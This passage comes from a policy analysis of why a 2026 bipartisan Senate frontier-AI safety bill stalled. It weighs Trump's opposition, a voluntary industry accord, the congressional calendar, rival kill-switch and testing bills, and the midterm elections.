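Rozen of Reuters wrote that the bill faced long odds even if Congress approved it, because Trump's remark about existing authorities suggested he would reject any bill setting new rules for AI. That is a sensible reading of his post, but no news report on the talks quotes Trump or a White House official threatening to veto the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz bill by name or offering to support it. That is unsurprising, because the White House usually states a formal position when a bill nears a floor vote, and this one had not been introduced.

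Trump's record was also more mixed than his posts suggested. In March his White House had asked Congress for a national AI law, and in July he had discussed Blackburn's package with her and Cruz. Fortune (2026) reported that his June 2 executive order set up voluntary government reviews of powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch. He seems to have objected to binding safety rules for AI companies, not to every AI law. He also favored overriding state laws, which the senators' draft would have done to a small extent. Nobody has reported whether the negotiators used that provision to seek his support.

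### The Republican leaders

Thune politely contradicted the president on the day of the posts. He told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He hoped to reintroduce the bill with Cruz soon. He also asked for a "light touch" and complained that some people always talk about the worst case.

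Two days earlier, several heads of AI companies had called for more government oversight. According to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Thune said he spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" for their bill. He thought Congress could deal with the most serious threats "without, in any way, harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson thought slowing American companies down would hand the lead in AI to China. This is a serious objection to letting the government block a model, since a six-month block would not hold back a Chinese competitor. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to take precautions, which might include protecting a model's weights from Chinese spies. The draft reportedly did both, so its effect on the race with China would have depended on how often the government blocked models.

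Johnson's public position shifted over three days. On Sunday he told NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but he warned against rushing and proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs. On Monday he said that "we may need to do something", while pointing to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. On Tuesday he said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China.

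David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had similarly argued that labs can slow down on their own if they think AI is moving too fast. But the senators were reportedly writing a duty that would also bind developers who don't want to be careful, and self-regulation does little to restrain them. Sacks's argument is a fair answer to a company asking Congress for a pause, which the senators were not proposing.

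Johnson's views mattered because the speaker largely decides which bills reach the House floor. The Associated Press described him as mostly deferring to the White House on AI. If he had refused to hold a vote, a Senate bill would have failed without Trump having to veto it.

Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the 2025 moratorium on state laws, rejected Trump's "hoax" label. He wanted the industry to launch "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what should happen to companies that broke the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. On September 29 he suggested a certification scheme, possibly like the international standards for quality management. His approach left room for a law eventually, but probably not in 2026. Because he was retiring, he could disagree with the president at less political risk than most Republicans.

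Majority Whip John Barrasso doubted there would be a vote, but did not mention Trump in the remarks Roll Call quoted. Rick Scott of Florida listed Congress's failures on election security and the budget, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Neither man blamed the president for the lack of action, but Republicans would be expected to avoid doing so in an election year whether or not he was the reason.

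Trump had made his own view plain, but other Republicans were moving toward regulation. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that development must slow.

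### The voluntary accord

The meeting Johnson had proposed took place at the White House on September 29. Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page voluntary accord (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Axios called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Roll Call called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

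The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. They would work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems worked as intended, and try to ensure their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

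Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it had no legal force. None of the reports on it mentions a penalty for breaking a promise or an official responsible for checking compliance. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who might sit on it.

| | Voluntary accord | Senators' draft, according to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
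| Basic obligation | Each company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely" | A legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Who must comply | The companies that signed | Developers of the most advanced models, whether they agree or not |
| Who checks | The company itself, its board and outside evaluators | The commerce secretary, who could ask for proof and send government auditors |
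| If a model is unsafe | No reported government power to stop it | The government could block its release, with a role for the courts |
| State laws | No reported effect | States could not enforce their laws on certain risks |

The accord was weaker on almost every point, but it did address hacking, which the senators' bill might not have covered.

Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser Sacks announced on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The text was consistent with Amodei's view. According to Roll Call, it included the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This is vague and committed nobody to a bill. But Trump signed it two weeks after writing that he was all the guardrail AI needed, so his opposition to legislation may have been less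 fixed than his posts suggested.

### Did the accord reduce the pressure to legislate?

The text the White House released on September 29 came too late to cause the standstill. Semafor had already published the story by Everett and Gold at 4:43 a.m. that day, hours before the executives had lunch with Trump.

On September 15, Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" the AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. A senator with doubts about the bill might have preferred to wait for the outcome of that meeting, though no source reports that anyone did. The day before the meeting, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the executives to receive a warm welcome and thought strict rules were unlikely to be high on the agenda.

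The accord allowed opponents of a bill, including any president or speaker who wanted to avoid legislation, to say that the companies deserved time to keep their promises. After the lunch, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

The pressure continued, however. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and there is no evidence that the one-page agreement reassured them. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that by October 2 the industry was bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, so it apparently did not expect the agreement to settle the matter.

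### How an expected veto can weaken a negotiation

A president can affect a negotiation before any bill reaches his desk. Klobuchar's side would have had to give up some state laws, and Cruz would have had to accept more federal authority over companies. Both would have annoyed allies as soon as the text came out, but would have got something in return only if the bill became law. A Democrat who would accept the deal if it had an even chance of passing might not risk a fight with labor unions and civil liberties groups over it if the president's opposition cut that chance to one in ten.

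Writing a bill that could survive a veto would have been harder still. If every member voted, an override would have taken 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if all 47 Senate Democrats voted to override, 20 Republicans would have had to vote against a president of their own party, and changes that attracted those Republicans might have driven Democrats away.

President Trump could also have blocked a bill passed at the end of the lame duck session by simply not signing it. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before the time runs out, an unsigned bill does not become law, and Congress cannot vote to override.

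An expected veto does not always discourage a deal. Senators can support a popular bill to show voters where they stand, knowing it will never take effect. Presidents also sign bills they have criticized, particularly when Congress attaches them to legislation the president needs.

### Did that happen here?

The evidence is mostly timing. Thune voiced doubts about the bill's traction the day after Trump's posts. He may have been thinking of the president or of the crowded Senate schedule. Semafor had earlier quoted a supporter of an AI framework who thought it could pass if Trump endorsed it and put "a little bit of weight behind it", but by mid-September that kind of help looked unlikely.

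But Cantwell's public objection and the disagreements that Gold reported came before Trump's posts. A September 11 Politico story, which Basu cited, also described the bill as facing an impasse. The negotiators already knew that Trump disliked regulating AI, so they may have taken his opposition into account from the beginning. If so, that did not stop Klobuchar from promising a bill in July.

Neither Cruz nor Punchbowl's unnamed sources blamed Trump when they explained the delay. Cruz had an obvious reason not to criticize a president of his own party, so his silence is weaker evidence than theirs that Trump wasn't to blame.

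The best evidence that Trump's opposition was not enough to stop the talks is that Cruz and Thune continued them after he had made it plain. Cruz was still defending the project on the Senate floor two weeks later, and according to the October report, the three senators were close to a proposal. But continuing to talk carried little political risk. Thune would have taken a real risk only by giving the bill floor time against the president's wishes, and without an agreed text he never had to decide whether to do so. Trump's opposition probably did more to reduce the bill's chances of becoming law than to prevent the senators from agreeing on a text.

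## How did the calendar and the election campaign affect the talks?

The senators were also short of time. On September 11, Rozen reported that the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 election and the Senate for about three. Rozen wrote that the calendar would "complicate passage" even if the negotiators reached an agreement.

### Why a bill could be introduced but not passed

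If the three senators had introduced their bill on Monday, September 14, at the start of the week Semafor's sources had in mind, the Commerce Committee might have held a markup in the second week, and Thune might have called the bill up in the third. A few determined senators could then have delayed the final vote past the end of that third week. After senators file for cloture, the Senate normally has to wait through a full day of session before voting on it, and opponents can demand up to 30 more hours of debate after that vote. The Senate often has to do this twice, once to take a bill up and again to pass it.

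The House was a bigger problem because it planned to leave at the end of the first week, before the committee in this example had voted. Unless members stayed in Washington or came back early, they would have had to pass the bill within days of first seeing it.

According to CBS News, the House Democrats who asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess accepted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about whether Congress had to act. But Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the six-week recess, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Democrats' request would have been harder to dismiss if both chambers had been ready to pass a bill.

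Introducing a bill takes far less time than bringing it to a vote, because a senator only has to hand in the text while the Senate is in session. Warner and Schatz introduced their AI Safety Board bill on September 24, less than six weeks before the election. The calendar therefore explains why Barrasso and Kennedy did not expect a vote, but not why Majority Leader Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz never filed their text.

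The calendar may still have mattered indirectly. A bill with no chance of a vote before November would have brought its sponsors some good press and given opponents weeks to attack the wording. Negotiators also tend to make their last concessions when a deadline leaves failure as the only alternative. Once Cruz was talking about a markup in the lame duck session, neither party had much to gain by settling in September. None of the negotiators gave this as a reason.

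The committee itself had time to take up the AI bill. On September 16, in the week when Semafor's sources thought that bill might appear, Cruz's committee approved a bill he had sponsored on "jawboning", the practice of officials pressuring private companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel*, 2026). Cruz could presumably have scheduled the AI bill that month if the negotiators had agreed on a text.

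### What the Senate did with its last week

Republican leaders decided against an early recess, so senators stayed in Washington longer than they had expected. They accomplished little in that time, according to *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026). The main achievement was the college sports bill, which was unlikely to pass the House. A vote to restrict stock trading by members of Congress and enforce voter ID failed. Susan Collins, a Republican defending her seat in Maine, did not get a vote on her bill to lower the cost of insulin. If Thune could not find time for a vulnerable colleague's priority, he would have had trouble justifying several days on a bill that divided his party.

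Senate leaders did find time for one vote related to AI, but they used it on a measure responding to concerns that data centers were raising energy costs. The measure failed on September 30. It was probably the one that News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had described two days earlier as "relatively toothless" and as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly act on before the election. Its failure is weak evidence of how a catastrophic-risk bill would have fared, since senators could easily disagree about electricity prices while agreeing about bioweapons.

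Thune had time to discuss frontier AI. On the evening of September 28, hours before Semafor published its story about the standstill, he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei in his Senate office. Nichols did not report what they discussed. The meeting would fit Punchbowl's later account of a dispute with Anthropic, but Amodei was also in town for a White House meeting the next day, and they could have discussed that instead.

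On September 30, Thune called the voluntary accord "a step in the right direction". He added that senators were still discussing "whether or not we can come up with some sort of a legislative framework" to write some protections into law. This suggests that he did not yet have a bill, rather than that he was waiting for floor time.

### The rival bills

The three senators' draft also had competition. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Five proposals received particular attention in September:

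| Sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Senator John Kennedy (R) | A "kill switch" in every system, controlled by the company |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (I) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development |
| Representative Ro Khanna (D) | Certification of new models, a new agency, and criminal penalties for companies |
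| Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | A kill switch, plus power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns |

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The Lieu-Moran bill was also a response to those incidents. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, and the bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm."

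These proposals took up very little of the Senate's time. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 15 that the sponsors of the three Senate proposals could not say when any of them might get a vote. More likely, the rival bills made it easier to reject a compromise. A senator who thought the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft was too weak or too strong could tell voters that he or she supported a different AI safety bill. No report on the talks attributes the delay to the rival bills.

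### Waiting for a Democratic Congress

In mid-September, some Democrats were already planning for a majority. Solender reported that Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House. By the end of the month, Nichols described Republicans' outlook as "getting bleaker by the day", and the party had to spend heavily in states Trump had won easily in 2024, including Texas and Ohio.

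Democrats had a good reason to hold out. Republicans controlled the committee and the floor in 2026, so any deal had to start with something Cruz and Thune could accept. In 2027, Democrats might be able to start with their own text. But Trump would still be president, and he would probably be more willing to veto a strict bill than a mild one. A Democrat who wanted a law soon, rather than a better bill, might have preferred to settle.

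The same forecast should have made the two Republicans more eager for a deal. If their party lost the Senate, Cruz would lose his committee chairmanship and Thune would lose control of the floor in January. Cruz's frustration on September 29 fits this, though he did not mention the possible loss of the Senate as a reason.

Democrats went on to win both chambers, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. In a letter released by his office on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, compared with the seven or more Democratic votes Republicans had needed in September. Overriding a veto would still take 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

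No source reports that Klobuchar, Cantwell or any other Democrat slowed the talks in the hope of a better deal in 2027. Waiting turned out well for Democrats, but that does not prove any of them did it on purpose. Klobuchar had less reason than most to delay because she was trying to leave the Senate.

### Klobuchar's campaign for governor

Klobuchar was running for governor of Minnesota while she negotiated. She won on November 3, defeating the Republican Lisa Demuth, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). She was in the middle of her Senate term, so she would have kept her seat if she had lost.

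The campaign gave Klobuchar reasons both to announce a deal and to delay one. A bill written with two leading Republicans would have helped show that she could work with the other party. But the draft also included a clause limiting state laws, which could have annoyed labor unions a few weeks before the election. She was running for governor, and in that office she would sign or veto Minnesota's AI laws, some of which might have conflicted with the clause.

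Campaigning also takes time. On October 21, Klobuchar debated Demuth in Rochester, Minnesota, around the time Punchbowl News reported that she, Cruz and Thune had been close to proposing a bill. Senate staff can keep drafting while a senator is on the road, so a busy October would not necessarily have stopped the work. Nobody in the coverage of the talks attributes the standstill to her campaign, and neither Cruz nor Klobuchar has publicly given it as a reason.

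Klobuchar's victory gave her a deadline, since she would become governor in January. The day after the election, she had not decided when to resign from the Senate, according to MPR News' *Klobuchar holds first press conference as governor-elect* (2026). The governor appoints a temporary senator to serve until a special election in November 2027, so if she resigned before taking office, the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, would choose her replacement. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026) suggests that she planned to stay until she could make the choice herself.

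If so, she would have been available for the whole lame duck session. But she was also putting together a state government, and other Democrats knew she would not be in the Senate to defend the deal in 2027. That probably made it harder for her to ask them for unpopular concessions.

### Polls and election spending

Polling gave both parties a reason to act on AI. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) cites a Reuters poll, published in October, in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. If senators were responding to opinion like this, it should have pushed the bill forward.

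The exit polls are harder to interpret. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" when choosing a candidate for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about bioweapons and one angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer. Politicians could more easily make a promise to the second voter. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named energy costs from data centers as one of his priorities for 2027. Similar thinking may have motivated the September 30 vote on data centers.

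Politicians also gain more in the polls from visible action than from resolving a dispute over the commerce secretary's powers. Many senators responded to voters' worries with new bills, letters or speeches that did not help the three negotiators.

There is no evidence that election spending by AI companies and safety groups affected these talks, though it could also have influenced members. Cruz did not mention it when he explained the delay, and neither did Punchbowl's sources, according to Newsquawk's summary. The spending would have mattered most to members who were facing voters and had to vote on the bill, which never came to a vote. Cruz last won reelection in 2024 and Thune in 2022, so neither was on the ballot.

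As majority leader, Thune had to think about the Republicans who were running in 2026. A floor vote on binding AI rules would have forced them to choose between a president who called the danger a hoax and voters who wanted regulation. Nichols described Republicans as "tiptoeing" around the question of whether Trump's unpopularity would hurt them. Thune may have wanted to spare them the vote, but no source reports this motive. Introducing the bill without scheduling a vote would have exposed them to much less risk.

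### What happened after November 3

The weeks after the election are a rough test of whether a lack of time was the main obstacle. If it was, the bill should have been easier to introduce once the campaign was over and Congress was back.

The three senators do not appear to have introduced their text by early December or tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Cruz's committee also does not appear to have held the lame-duck markup he mentioned in September.

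The defense bill would have been a good vehicle for the senators' text, because adding it there would have saved floor time and Trump could not have rejected the AI section without vetoing the whole bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could use must-pass bills this way. Nichols listed the defense bill among the items Congress had to pass in the lame duck, along with government funding, the farm bill and the renewal of a surveillance law. AI guardrails were on a second list of things Congress might do. But the senators may not have had any agreed text to add to the defense bill.

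Congress remained interested in AI. In November, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus to work on safety legislation, according to Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026). On December 3, senators questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chip smuggling. Among Democrats, however, most discussion of safety rules was about the following year. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a debate over how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, and on December 4 its *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) also discussed the coming Congress.

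AI had also become an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Schumer, and Hickenlooper wrote to ask both men for a "day-one plan" for regulation. Hickenlooper wanted support for outside evaluators and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Giella reported that Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers.

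In the House, Lori Trahan planned to push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and for a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI causes harm, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters.

Van Hollen's and Trahan's plans went further than the optional audits reported in the September draft. Democrats who expected to write the next bill had little reason to accept less in December. Investors also seem to have expected stricter rules. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly over concern that the new Congress would slow AI development.

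The election gave the negotiators more time, but it also gave Democrats a better alternative to a deal with Cruz and Thune. A bill introduced in December would have expired when that Congress ended in early January, and Congress had a long list of other work to finish. Even if the senators had agreed on the full text, they could have decided that introducing the bill was pointless.

Publishing the text would still have had some use, because it would have given the next Congress a bipartisan starting point and finally let outsiders read it. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy center, criticized Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023 and urged the next leader not to repeat the mistake. Klobuchar in particular would have had something to leave behind. If she, Cruz and Thune had a finished bill by November, it is hard to see why they didn't publish it.
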